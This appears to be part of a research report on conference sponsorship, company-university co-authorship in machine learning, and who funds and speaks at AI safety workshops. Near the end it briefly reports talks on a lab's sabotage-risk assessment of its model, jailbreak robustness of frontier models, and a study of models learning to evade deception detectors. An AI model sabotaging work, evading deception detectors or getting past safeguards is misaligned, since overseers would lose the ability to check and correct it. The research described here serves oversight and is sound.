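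Prices for the same sponsorship tier can differ widely between conferences. At AISTATS (2026), a smaller conference on AI and statistics, a Diamond package costs $15,000, less than ICML charges for a Ruby package without a booth. ICML's Bronze package costs as much as Platinum at the security conference ACM CCS. Averages of sponsor tiers, like those in the security study, are therefore unreliable for comparing conferences.

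### Expo sessions are separate from the programme

The right to apply for an Expo session is the closest thing to stage time that exhibitors can buy. At NeurIPS (2026) the Expo is a one-day event in Sydney about ideas "being developed in an industrial context". It takes place the day before the exhibition hall opens. Only Diamond and Platinum exhibitors may apply, and each can submit one proposal for a talk or panel, one for a demonstration and one for a workshop. The Expo team reviews the proposals and can reject them, and it doesn't want sessions that are purely sales or marketing.

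The Expo's rules describe something like a small applied conference. The registration page of NeurIPS (2026) describes it more directly as a forum for sponsors to show their technology, make announcements or hold a press conference.

In 2025 the Expo had 20 demonstrations, 19 talks or panels and 11 workshops, according to NeurIPS (2025). The conference accepted 5,290 papers, so including these 50 sessions by mistake would hardly change a count of presentations. It could considerably change a count of stage time, because only 87 of the papers had oral presentations and the rest were posters. At the lengths set for 2026 (one hour for a talk, two for a demonstration and three for a workshop), the Expo sessions would fill 92 hours.

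The 2025 list had 57 Diamond and Platinum exhibitors, so at least seven of them gave no Expo session, either because they didn't apply or because the organisers turned them down. Paying didn't guarantee a session, but no company could get one without paying, whereas anyone can submit a paper. Expo sessions are therefore comparable to Black Hat's sponsored sessions rather than to the reviewed programme.

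They may be worth counting as exchange, though. In ICML's *Sponsor Expo* for 2025, Amazon described two systems in use at its pharmacy, including an AI assistant for customer support that Amazon credits with cutting the rate of contact with human staff by 11 percent. The talk advertises Amazon, but university researchers also learn from it how a language model performed with real customers. They would find that hard to learn otherwise, and a study of author lists would miss this kind of exchange.

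Companies can also give talks at their booths without review. NeurIPS's *Venue Information* (2026) bans loudspeaker talks at booths in Sydney, so audiences there have to listen through wireless headphones.

### How concentrated is the money at one conference?

The tiers on ICML's 2025 list match those on its 2026 price list, except for Ruby, which had no buyers listed in 2025. The 2026 price of each exhibitor's tier therefore gives a rough estimate of what that exhibitor paid in 2025.

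| Tier | Exhibitors | Price each | Total | Share per exhibitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 11 | $100,000 | $1,100,000 | 3.0% |
| Platinum | 11 | $80,000 | $880,000 | 2.4% |
| Gold | 20 | $45,000 | $900,000 | 1.4% |
| Silver | 6 | $30,000 | $180,000 | 0.9% |
| Bronze | 13 | $20,000 | $260,000 | 0.6% |
| Book publisher | 5 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 0.03% |
| Total | 66 | | $3,325,000 | |

Squaring the shares and adding them up gives the Herfindahl index:

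11 × 0.030² + 11 × 0.024² + 20 × 0.014² + 6 × 0.009² + 13 × 0.006² + 5 × 0.0003² ≈ 0.021

(The result uses unrounded shares.) That is equivalent to about 48 equal sponsors. The Gini index for the same list is 0.34.

The fixed price of the top tier accounts for much of the low concentration among sponsors. Google could easily afford more than $100,000, but ICML sells no more expensive tier. If ICML had let it pay $1 million, Google's share would have been 24 percent instead of 3 percent, and the Herfindahl index would have been 0.068, equivalent to about 15 equal sponsors. ACM CCS, by contrast, sets no upper limit on its Diamond tier.

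Some exhibitors are related. Google owns Kaggle, Microsoft owns LinkedIn, and D. E. Shaw Research, which simulates molecules, is a sister organisation of the trading firm D. E. Shaw. Counting each pair as one sponsor raises the index only to 0.024, and the D. E. Shaw pair then has the largest share, at 6 percent.

The money is much more concentrated by industry than by company. At these prices, the 14 trading firms on the list paid a total of $915,000, or 28 percent of all sponsorship. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, IBM, ByteDance, Tencent, Huawei and Baidu together paid 20 percent. Google, the only leading lab on the list, paid 3 percent, or 4 percent with Kaggle. ICML could lose any one sponsor without much trouble, but it would have more difficulty if the trading firms all cut their recruiting budgets in the same year.

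These are list prices, and the real payments will differ. ICML may have charged less in 2025 than in 2026, although if every price rose by the same percentage, the shares and both indices would be unchanged. Some exhibitors may have negotiated discounts. The estimate also leaves out neptune.ai, which sponsored a "De-Stress Puppy Lounge" at an unlisted price. Companies also spend money that doesn't go to the conference, such as an additional $17,300 or so for a ready-made Diamond booth at ICML 2026 in Seoul, according to the exhibitor kit for ICML (2026).

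Even so, the gap with security conferences is too big for pricing errors to explain. The Herfindahl index can't fall below one divided by the number of sponsors, so a typical academic security conference, with 10 to 16 sponsors, had an index of at least 0.06 to 0.10. That is three to five times the ICML figure. Black Hat had so many sponsors that its index could have been as low as 0.006. ICML falls between the two kinds of security conference on this measure, mainly because of its number of sponsors.

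Workshop sponsorship can be far more concentrated. DL4C's *Sponsors* (2025) lists only one sponsor, the Chinese quantitative fund Ubiquant, for a workshop on deep learning for code at NeurIPS 2025, which gives a Herfindahl index of 1, the maximum. No entry on the main NeurIPS sponsor list matches Ubiquant.

### Sponsorship across computer science

A company with 3 percent of the sponsorship at one conference could still matter a lot if it sponsored dozens of others. The best evidence on this is Wang's study of corporate sponsors, which covers 172 conferences rated excellent or exceptional in ICORE, a ranking run by computer science societies. Wang went through the websites and printed proceedings of all 2,670 editions from 2000 to 2024 by hand and found 3,474 corporate sponsors.

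Wang then built a network linking companies to the conferences they sponsored. Each link's weight is the number of years the company sponsored that conference, regardless of how much it paid.

The 19,124 sponsorships are very unevenly spread, more so among companies (Gini index 0.76) than among conferences (0.49). Fewer than 20 percent of the companies account for 80 percent of the sponsorships, while nearly 40 percent of the conferences account for the same share. Only about 0.5 percent of the companies, or roughly 17, have strong ties both within and outside their own part of the network.

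Inequality is higher across the field (0.76) than at ICML (0.34) because some companies sponsor many conferences every year, while others try one and never return. Within one conference, every company appears once and the price list limits how much each can pay. The long period also makes the inequality look greater, since a company founded in 2020 had at most five years to build up sponsorships, while IBM had 25. Wang counts a renamed company as a new one, which has the opposite effect because it splits some of the largest sponsors, such as Facebook (now Meta).

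The number of sponsors at machine learning conferences rose sharply between 2015 and 2024, both per conference and in total. CVPR, a conference in the related field of computer vision, set the record for a single event in 2017, with more than 100 corporate sponsors. Sponsorship across computer science dipped after 2020. Wang suggests that online conferences during the pandemic gave sponsors less visibility, but doesn't test this.

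Wang also ranked the conferences with a method called BiRank, a relative of the PageRank algorithm that Google developed for web search. A conference scores highly if high-scoring companies sponsor it often, and a company scores highly if it often sponsors high-scoring conferences. Because each score depends on the others, the computer calculates them in rounds. In each round a conference's new score is

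α × (the scores its sponsors pass on) + (1 − α) × (its starting score),

and a similar rule updates the companies. Wang averaged the results for values of α between 0.6 and 0.95. CVPR and NeurIPS came out far ahead of every other conference.

To compare machine learning with cybersecurity, Wang measured how well the sponsorship ranking of conferences agreed with two academic measures of their standing. The correlation used is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

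| Field | Agreement with impact score | Agreement with h5-index |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0.77 (14 conferences) | 0.74 (12 conferences) |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 0.32 (16 conferences) | 0.45 (11 conferences) |

(The impact score reflects how many leading scientists publish at a conference, and the h5-index reflects citations over five years.)

In machine learning, companies favour the conferences that academics rate most highly. In security the link is weaker, and neither correlation is statistically significant. The difference between the two fields could well be chance, because the number of conferences is small and a rough test of the difference between 0.77 and 0.32 gives a p-value of about 0.1. If the difference is real, perhaps security vendors choose events where they can meet customers, or save their money for Black Hat and RSA, which Wang's study doesn't cover.

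The close agreement in machine learning also means that a conference's prestige could explain any link between its sponsorship and its share of joint papers.

Wang gives one Gini index for companies across all of computer science and none for individual fields, so the study doesn't show whether sponsorship is as concentrated in machine learning as in security. The underlying data could be used to compare the two fields.

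### How much of a conference's income comes from sponsors?

Wang cites *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, a 2022 article by Jazwinska on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. "Tech industry" now looks too narrow for machine learning, where many of the largest sponsors are trading firms. Whether sponsors control the funding depends on how much the conferences earn from other sources, mainly registration fees.

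The estimated $3.3 million for ICML 2025 comes to roughly $415 for each of about 8,000 attendees. If the average attendee paid $600 to register, sponsors supplied about 41 percent of the combined income from sponsorship and registration. If the average was $1,000, they supplied about 29 percent. NeurIPS 2025 had about 25,000 people on site. At ICML's prices, NeurIPS exhibitors would have paid around $7.8 million, or $312 per attendee, which would be about 34 percent of combined income with a $600 average fee and 24 percent with a $1,000 average. These fees are only illustrations, and students usually pay less than company employees.

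On these figures, attendees pay for most of the conference, though sponsors are important. ICML (2026) sold out for the first time, with 20,456 people registered to attend in person, more than double the previous year's attendance. Attendees may therefore now pay an even larger share, unless sponsorship also doubled or fees fell.

Sponsors' money matters more to some attendees than to others. NeurIPS says an important use of exhibitor funds is helping researchers who couldn't otherwise afford to come, and ICLR (2025) credits its sponsors with paying for free registrations and travel grants. ICLR's 2026 sponsor list also shows that Apple and Together AI contributed to a separate Participation Support Fund. If sponsors left, a professor with a large grant would probably pay a higher fee and attend anyway, but a student from a university with no travel budget might not attend.

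If the nonprofits that run these conferences separate sponsorship from registration fees in their accounts, those accounts would be a better source than price lists. They would also show whether exhibitors pay the listed prices.

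## How much do companies and universities mix on the programme of machine learning conferences?

Sponsors can't buy a place among the reviewed papers at NeurIPS or ICML, but their employees can submit work like anyone else, and many do. Over the past decade, roughly four in ten papers at the main AI conferences had a company author, and most of those probably had a university author too. These figures can't be compared directly with those for security conferences.

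### Company authorship rose until about 2020

In 2005 about 10 percent of papers at ICML and NeurIPS had a company author. By 2019 the share had reached about 30 percent at ICML and 35 percent at NeurIPS.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) examined 56,800 papers from 2014 to 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. Among the papers that reported experiments, the share with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined.

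The study is mainly about whether papers share their code and data. Coakley and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer a list of questions about each paper, including whether any author worked at a company. To check the answers, they labelled 160 randomly chosen papers by hand, and the model was right about company authorship in 153 of them.

We can also use their accuracy figures to work out how common company authors were. The model found 97 percent of the company papers in the sample, and 93 percent of the papers it labelled as company papers were labelled correctly. In a sample of 160, both percentages fit only if there were 68 company papers, or 42.5 percent. Because the sample is small, the average for the whole period could be anywhere from about 35 to 50 percent.

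This average is higher than the 2019 figures for ICML and NeurIPS, even though 2019 falls within the peak. Chance could explain part of the gap, but the two counts probably also differ in whom they treat as a company author, so joining them into a single trend would be a mistake.

A falling share doesn't necessarily mean that companies publish fewer papers, since universities' output may simply have grown faster. Coakley and colleagues write that the number of industry papers has declined since the peak, but the five conferences grew from 6,616 papers in 2021 to 12,026 in 2024. The number of company papers would have fallen over those years only if their share had dropped by at least 45 percent, for example from 40 percent to 22 percent.

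Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies have become more reluctant to publish work close to their products, and that the company papers that remain may be essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds. They cite as evidence that since 2018 company papers have documented their methods more thoroughly than purely academic ones. This evidence is weak, because the difference between the two groups over the whole period could be due to chance.

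### Most company papers have a university co-author

Coakley and colleagues put mixed and company-only papers into one category because they had too few company-only papers to test the model on. They had tuned it on 400 AAAI and IJCAI papers from 2013 to 2016 that researchers had already labelled by hand. Of these, 69 had a company author, but only 11 had company authors alone. The other 58 were mixed, which is 84 percent of the company papers and 14.5 percent of all 400.

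Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, did separate the two. They collected 20,549 papers from AAAI and IJCAI between 2010 and 2023, used software to extract the authors' affiliations from the PDFs, and matched these to a public register of research organisations. When automatic methods disagreed about an institution, people looked it up. These manual checks took about 35 hours.

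The study found 1,919 mixed papers, or 9 percent of the total. The mixed share was flat until 2017, rose from 2018 until 2020 or 2021, and then fell. Company authorship at the five conferences rose and fell at the same time.

The 9 percent figure is probably too low. The hand-labelled papers came from the same two conferences, and 14.5 percent of them were mixed even though they date from before the rise. The software sometimes misses affiliations, and if it misses the only company affiliation on a paper, the paper looks purely academic. The trend is more reliable than the figure itself, as long as the software missed a similar proportion of affiliations each year.

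A few companies account for much of the mixing at AAAI and IJCAI. Yamauchi and Katsurai count 612 mixed papers for Microsoft Research Asia and 544 for Alibaba, but only 57 for Google. Together, Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba appear on up to 60 percent of all mixed papers. Eight of the ten most frequent academic partners are in mainland China, and the other two are Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Carnegie Mellon in the United States. The results may not apply to ICML or NeurIPS, where other companies could be more active.

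Academics were usually the first authors of the mixed papers, and the topics were much like those of other papers. In computer science, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work, often a doctoral student. A student who interns at Alibaba for a summer and then writes up the project with colleagues there and a university supervisor would produce this pattern. If internships explain many of the mixed papers, companies and universities are exchanging people as well as ideas.

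### Newer figures from preprints

The most recent figures come from preprints, which authors post online without peer review. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) uses papers from 2021 to 2025 in the AI category of the preprint server arXiv. A language model sorted the papers by their authors' affiliations, using email addresses where the affiliations were unclear.

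The model left more than a third of the 2025 papers unclassified. The last column of the table below estimates the shares after dividing up these papers.

| Type of paper, 2025 | Papers | Share of all papers | Share without unknowns | Share with unknowns divided up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic only | 18,335 | 40.9% | 64.6% | 63.7% |
| Industry only | 2,594 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Mixed | 7,441 | 16.6% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
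| Unknown | 16,462 | 36.7% | | |
| Total | 44,832 | 100% | | |

To find out what the unknown papers were, Maganur and Kejriwal checked a random 50 of them by hand. They found that 31 were academic, 15 were mixed and 4 came from industry alone. If 30 percent of all the unknown papers were mixed, the total number of mixed papers would be

7,441 + 0.30 × 16,462 ≈ 12,380,

or 27.6 percent of the 44,832.

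Because the sample was only fifty papers, the true share of mixed papers among the unknowns could plausibly be from 19 to 44 percent, which would put the overall mixed share between about 24 and 33 percent. This range doesn't account for mistakes in the papers that the model did classify. In a test on 100 papers, the model classified 93 correctly.

The data for December 2025 are also incomplete. The model labelled only 12 of more than 3,000 papers that month as mixed, compared with the usual 15 to 25 percent. Most of the missing mixed papers are probably among the unknowns, where the hand check could have found them.

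Whether the mixed share declined also depends on how the unknown papers are treated. If they are left out, the share fell from 29.7 percent in 2021 to 26.2 percent in 2025. If they are divided up according to each year's hand check, it went from 26.6 to 27.6 percent, which is no real change. This second estimate depends on how the 50 papers checked each year were classified.

Nonprofits and government bodies are a further complication. When the model relied on email addresses, it treated those ending in .gov or .mil as academic and those ending in .com or .ai as industry, and it left some .org addresses unclassified. An AI safety nonprofit could end up in any of the three groups. (Yamauchi and Katsurai counted every organisation in the register that wasn't a company as academic.)

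Preprints also differ from conference papers, since many never get through peer review and some companies may post work that they don't submit anywhere. Still, about 76 percent of the preprints with a company author were mixed, close to the 84 percent among the older, hand-labelled company papers from AAAI and IJCAI. If roughly four in ten papers at the five conferences had a company author, and about 80 percent of those were mixed, then about a third of all papers at these conferences were mixed. This estimate is rough because it combines a small sample with proportions from other sets of papers.

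### Less mixing than chance would produce

To judge whether a quarter or a third is a lot, Maganur and Kejriwal compare the number of mixed papers with the number expected if authors teamed up at random. Larger teams are more likely to include someone from each sector by chance, so the expected number depends on team size.

Suppose 70 percent of authors are academics and 30 percent work for companies, which is close to the proportions in the data. The chance that five randomly chosen authors are all academics is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, and the chance that all five work for companies is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. The remaining 83 percent of five-person teams would be mixed. If only 25 percent are actually mixed, the score is 25 divided by 83, or 0.30. A score of 1 would mean that authors choose co-authors without regard to whether they work for a company or a university.

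The monthly scores mostly fell between 0.23 and 0.37, or between 0.33 and 0.47 when the unknown papers were divided up. They showed no lasting upward trend, although the average team grew from 4.4 authors in 2021 to 5.5 in 2025. Mixed papers had larger teams than purely academic ones, with about 7 authors in 2025 compared with fewer than 5.

Maganur and Kejriwal describe collaboration as "suppressed" and suggest that the cost of computing power is a likely reason, since only companies can afford the most expensive research. The low scores don't show this, because hardly anyone chooses co-authors at random. People write papers with their supervisors, students and officemates, who mostly have the same employer. Sorting authors by country or by university would also give scores well below 1. A better test of the computing explanation is whether scores are lower in areas that need more computing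 power. The study's subfield scores don't fit that explanation well, since research on human-computer interaction scored lower than research on language models and other language technology.

Teams got bigger, which should have brought more company and university researchers together, but the share of papers that had both hardly changed.

### Google's papers at ICML 2026

Google Research (2026) lists more than 130 accepted papers at ICML 2026, where Google was a Diamond sponsor. ICML accepted 6,552 of the 24,661 papers submitted to its main track, according to ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Google therefore had at least one author on about 2 percent of the papers.

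That is close to the estimated 3 percent of ICML's 2025 sponsorship money that came from Google, but the similarity is a coincidence. ICML's top package has a fixed price, so Google would pay the same with 130 papers or none, as would a trading firm in the same tier. Testing whether reviewers favour sponsors would require knowing how many papers Google submitted. If it submitted about 490, its acceptance rate was 27 percent, the same as everyone else's. A higher rate could mean favouritism or just better papers, though ICML makes favouritism harder by hiding authors' names from most of the people who judge the papers.

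The 2 percent also depends on full counting. *QuArch*, with 27 authors, and *Rational Transductors*, with one, each add one paper to Google's total. Fractional counting would lower Google's share, because many of the papers have outside co-authors.

Google's 2 percent of ICML papers is small next to the share with any company author. If a third of ICML's papers had one, that would be nearly 2,200 papers, and Google would be on about 6 percent of them. Most company papers at machine learning conferences would therefore come from other companies. Even if company authorship rose and fell with sponsorship, we could not necessarily conclude anything about the labs.

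### Co-authorship and cross-participation measure different things

About a quarter of the papers had both company and university authors. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 5 to 7 percent of speakers who appeared at more than one type of security venue, because it is a share of papers rather than people.

The share of papers with both company and university authors can be much higher than the share of authors who work for companies. In a hypothetical conference with 100 papers, each paper has five authors who appear on no other paper. On 25 of the papers, one author works for a company and the other four work for universities. The other 75 papers have no company authors. Mixed papers make up 25 percent of the programme, but only 25 of the 500 authors, or 5 percent, work for companies.

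Neither percentage measures how many of the 500 also speak at industry events. Cross-participation could be anywhere from zero to 100 percent, and the mixed share would still be 25 percent.

The two measures also capture different kinds of exchange, and a field could easily have a lot of one and little of the other. Co-authors usually work together for months and may share data, code and computers. Someone who speaks at another type of venue may spend an hour there, but could reach hundreds of people who would never read the co-authors' paper.

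### What a like-for-like comparison would count

The simplest fair comparison would use the mixed share in both fields. Researchers should sort affiliations at the four academic security conferences by the same rules as for NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They should also use the same years, since company authorship has risen and fallen, and report results by team size.

The other option is to measure cross-participation in machine learning by matching authors at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR against speakers at industry events over several years, as Walter and colleagues did for security. The main difficulty would be choosing the industry events. Black Hat is open to speakers from any company, but many large AI industry events, such as Nvidia's GTC, belong to a single company that decides who speaks. It would also be better to count only the author who presents each paper, which the security study didn't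 do.

Google's schedule for ICML 2026 allows a very small version of this test. At least five of Google's six Expo presenters were also authors of papers on Google's list. Google also scheduled 23 people, some of them Expo presenters, to give talks or answer questions at its booth, and at least six of the 23 were authors too. Both proportions are far above the 7 percent of information security speakers who appeared at another type of venue.

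This test is much easier to pass than the one in the security study, though, because a company that sends researchers to present papers can ask them to give a booth talk while they are there. An academic who wants to speak at Black Hat has to submit a separate proposal and make a separate trip. Google also does far more research than most exhibitors. Still, the example shows that the people on the commercial side of a machine learning conference may be the same people who write its papers.

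Name matching would be a problem here too, since the booth schedule lists a Sam Holt and one of the papers lists a Samuel Holt, presumably the same person.

### Invited speakers often have a post in each sector

Invited talks should be counted separately because they don't go through peer review. The table lists the invited speakers' positions, as given by ICML for 2026 and NeurIPS for 2025.

| Speaker | Conference | Company post | University or institute post |
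|---|---|---|---|
| Susan Athey | ICML 2026 | None | Stanford |
| Pascale Fung | ICML 2026 | AMI Labs | Hong Kong University of Science and Technology |
| Sham Kakade | ICML 2026 | None | Harvard |
| Arvind Narayanan | ICML 2026 | None | Princeton |
| Aviv Regev | ICML 2026 | Genentech | None |
| Verena Rieser | ICML 2026 | Google DeepMind | Heriot-Watt (honorary) |
| Kyunghyun Cho | NeurIPS 2025 | Genentech | New York University |
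| Yejin Choi | NeurIPS 2025 | Nvidia | Stanford |
| Melanie Mitchell | NeurIPS 2025 | None | Santa Fe Institute |
| Andrew Saxe | NeurIPS 2025 | None | University College London |
| Richard Sutton | NeurIPS 2025 | Keen Technologies, ExperienceFlow.ai | University of Alberta |
| Zeynep Tufekci | NeurIPS 2025 | New York Times (columnist) | Princeton |

Six of the twelve speakers had a company post, not counting Tufekci's newspaper column, and all of them except Regev also had a university post. If those five count as half company and half university, companies had 3.5 of the twelve talks, or 29 percent. The share is 50 percent if the five count fully as company speakers, and 8 percent if only Regev does. With so few talks, inviting one different speaker could also change the share by up to 8 percentage points.

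Mixed papers and cross-participation are poor measures of the exchange that happens through these speakers. Choi can take a problem from Nvidia to her students at Stanford without writing a joint paper or attending a different kind of conference. But an honorary chair may involve very little time at the university, so a list of posts can make the two sectors look closer than they are.

Few of the company speakers came from the best-known AI labs. Rieser works for Google DeepMind, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI had no speaker at either conference. The drug company Genentech had two speakers.

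NeurIPS 2026 has more than twice as many invited speakers as the year before, with six in Sydney, four in Paris and three in Atlanta, according to NeurIPS. The Sydney talks emphasise scientific discovery and industrial applications, while those in Paris lean toward mathematics, explainability and climate. Counting company speakers at only one site could therefore be misleading.

Company researchers also help run the conference. On the 2026 NeurIPS organising committee, one of the four program chairs works for Google DeepMind, and two of the five tutorial chairs work for Google or Google DeepMind. All four chairs of the evaluations and datasets track work for companies (Ant Group, Cohere, the drug company GSK and Google DeepMind), though two of them also hold academic posts. Coakley and colleagues excluded an earlier version of this track from their study, so their figures for company authorship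 don't cover a part of NeurIPS where companies may be especially active.

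## Who sponsors, organises and speaks at AI safety events?

AI safety events are much smaller than NeurIPS or ICML, and few publish a long list of sponsors. Among the backers they name, philanthropic donors are more prominent than labs. Labs still send many speakers. At three alignment workshops between December 2025 and July 2026, about a fifth of the speakers worked for a lab.

That figure comes from a hand-picked sample of ten events from 2025 and 2026. The sample is too small for a statistical test, and another ten events could produce a different figure.

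### Ten events compared

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, ran three of the ten events. It reports that more than 300 people attended its San Diego workshop just before NeurIPS (*San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, 2025), more than 200 attended the one in London (*London Alignment Workshop 2026*, 2026), and nearly 200 attended the one in Seoul, held alongside ICML (*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, 2026).

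The other seven vary more. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a nonprofit, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. AIES is a peer-reviewed conference on AI, ethics and society. SaTML covers the security, privacy and fairness of machine learning and, according to IEEE (2026), brings together researchers and practitioners from academia and industry. South Korea's science ministry hosted the *Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security (SFASS)* (2026), an event by ETRI and the AI Safety Institute. The last three are Stanford Security Lab's *The Real World AI Security conference 2026* (2026), Foresight Institute's *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop* (2026) and FMAI, a workshop on failures of AI agents at ICML 2026.

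Public research institutes count as universities, and Alibaba counts as a lab because it develops the Qwen models. A person with posts in two sectors counts as half a person in each. For example, FAR.AI lists Yoshua Bengio under the nonprofit LawZero, the University of Montreal and the research institute Mila, so he counts as half a nonprofit speaker and half a university speaker. "Missing" means the information is unavailable, so an event whose sponsors are marked "missing" may well have some.

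| Event | Entry | Named sponsors or funders | Organisers | Date of page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego Alignment Workshop, December 2025 | Expression of interest | None for the event; FAR.AI names five funders of its own | 1.5 lab, 1.5 university, 2 nonprofit | 16 December 2025 |
| London Alignment Workshop, March 2026 | Expression of interest | As above | 1 lab, 1 university, 2 nonprofit | 17 March 2026 |
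| Seoul Alignment Workshop, July 2026 | Expression of interest | As above | 2 university | 28 July 2026 |
| IASEAI '25, February 2025 | Invitation only | Future of Life Institute, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Missing | February 2025 |
| AIES, October 2025 | Peer review for papers | Google, IBM, Lenovo, JPMorgan Chase, AE Studio, two academic bodies, US National Science Foundation | 7 university, 1 other company | October 2025 |
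| SaTML, March 2026 | Peer review for papers | BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute; others missing | 3 university | 2026, no day given |
| Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security, July 2026 | Registration | AIM Intelligence, Google, Microsoft, MLCommons, Future of Life Institute | 2 government bodies | 2026, no day given |
| Real World AI Security, June 2026 | Committee chooses talks | Missing | Stanford Security Lab | 2026, no day given |
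| Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop, 2026 | Missing | Missing | Foresight Institute, a nonprofit | 2026, no day given |
| FMAI workshop at ICML, July 2026 | Missing | Missing | Missing | 2026, no day given |

Universities and nonprofits do most of the organising. Only one of the eight AIES organisers came from a company: Kush Varshney of IBM Research, one of the two conference chairs (AIES, 2025). All five chairs for the next edition come from universities (AIES, 2026). SaTML's programme chairs were Konrad Rieck of BIFOLD and Rachel Cummings of Columbia University (BIFOLD, *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions*, 2026). Lea Schönherr of CISPA, a German security research centre, co-chaired the conference (CISPA, 2026).

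Labs have a bigger role in FAR.AI's workshops. FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop* (2025) lists the full programme committee, which included Adam Kalai of OpenAI and Roger Grosse, who works at both Anthropic and the University of Toronto. FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop* (2026) names Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind. The Seoul committee had two professors, one from KAIST in South Korea and one from Fudan University in China.

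### Who was on stage

Five of the ten events have speaker lists that can be at least partly sorted by sector. The table counts each speaker once per event and includes chairs and moderators.

| Event | Labs | Other companies | Universities | Nonprofits | Governments | Missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego Alignment Workshop | 10 | 0 | 17 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 37 |
| London Alignment Workshop | 8 | 1 | 11.5 | 8 | 5.5 | 0 | 34 |
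| Seoul Alignment Workshop | 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 26 |
| AIES 2025 (invited speakers) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| FMAI workshop (first two announced) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Labs supplied 27 percent of the speakers in San Diego, 24 percent in London and 8 percent in Seoul (excluding one speaker whose employer is missing). Three people at these workshops had posts in two sectors, but none worked at a lab, so counting them differently wouldn't change the percentages.

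Counting only the featured speakers would change the labs' share of speakers a lot. The San Diego event page features six speakers, four of them (67 percent) from labs. In London, two of the six featured speakers came from labs, and in Seoul, one of eleven. About three quarters of all the speakers in San Diego came from outside the labs, but a researcher who relied on promotional pages could easily conclude that labs dominated the workshop.

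Location probably explains some of the difference between the workshops. All eight lab speakers in London worked for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in the city. The two in Seoul came from OpenAI and Alibaba.

The labs' share of speakers also follows their share of the programme committee. They had 30 percent of the committee seats in San Diego, 25 percent in London and none in Seoul. With only three events, this could be a coincidence, and Anthropic had only one speaker in San Diego despite Grosse's seat on the committee. But committee members affect the count directly when they give talks themselves, as four of the five did in San Diego and two of the four did in London. Neither of the two in Seoul spoke. NeurIPS bars workshop organisers from giving talks at their own workshops.

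The three workshops had 87 different speakers in all. Only eight spoke at more than one workshop, and three of those eight work for FAR.AI.

Speakers at the Foresight Institute's workshop included people from Flashbots, Protocol Labs and World, which all work on blockchain technology. The number of company speakers there would therefore be a poor measure of exchange with frontier AI developers.

### What the lab speakers talked about

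Some of the lab talks described internal company processes that university researchers would find hard to see from outside. Maja Trębacz said that an AI model reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code, and that more than 80 percent of developers' reactions were positive. Sam Bowman went through Anthropic's 60-page assessment of the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model, which took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people.

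Information also went to the labs. Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every frontier model remained vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. However, the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Such findings give labs a useful outside check on their own safety work.

A speaker's employer doesn't always indicate whose research is being presented. In London, Stefan Heimersheim of Google DeepMind presented work from the *Obfuscation Atlas*, a study of how models learn to evade deception detectors. Four months later, Chris Cundy of FAR.AI presented the study in Seoul. Counting talks by the speaker's employer therefore puts the same project once under labs and once under nonprofits.

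### Getting in

The two academic conferences select papers by peer review. In 2025, AIES accepted 238 of the 748 papers it sent to reviewers, or 32 percent. It accepted the same share of 468 papers in 2024. People without a paper can pay to attend. Early in-person fees for AIES 2026 range from $250 for student members of either sponsoring society to $450 for nonmembers, according to AIES (2026).

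FAR.AI asks people who want to attend or speak at an Alignment Workshop to fill in a form (*Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment*). IASEAI '25 was free but by invitation only, and would-be participants had to send a statement of interest or an abstract (Civic Tech Guide, *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*).

The workshops in London and Seoul were off the record by default. Journalists could attend but could report a conversation only if the participant clearly agreed. FAR.AI posts recorded talks on YouTube, so outsiders can study the presentations but not the discussions around them. People from rival labs and governments may talk more frankly under such a rule, so some of the most valuable exchanges may be missing from the public record.

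The public lists also have gaps. The London event page includes Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind and Owain Evans of the nonprofit Truthful AI, but neither appears in FAR.AI's summary of the talks. Adding both would raise the labs' share from 24 to 25 percent. FAR.AI's event page for Seoul, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), lists two people missing from the summary, Evans and Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto.

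### Philanthropic money and lab money

FAR.AI names its own funders but not sponsors for individual workshops. It secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The main supporters include the philanthropic funders Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as well as the AI Safety Fund and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

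The money also pays for researchers, fellowships and a new governance team, so the amount spent on workshops is unknown. FAR.AI said it would hold three Alignment Workshops a year instead of two.

Some lab money reaches FAR.AI through the AI Safety Fund. The fund is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. But none of FAR.AI's main funders is a lab, and FAR.AI hasn't published how much of the $30 million came from the fund, so calling the workshops lab-funded would be an overstatement.

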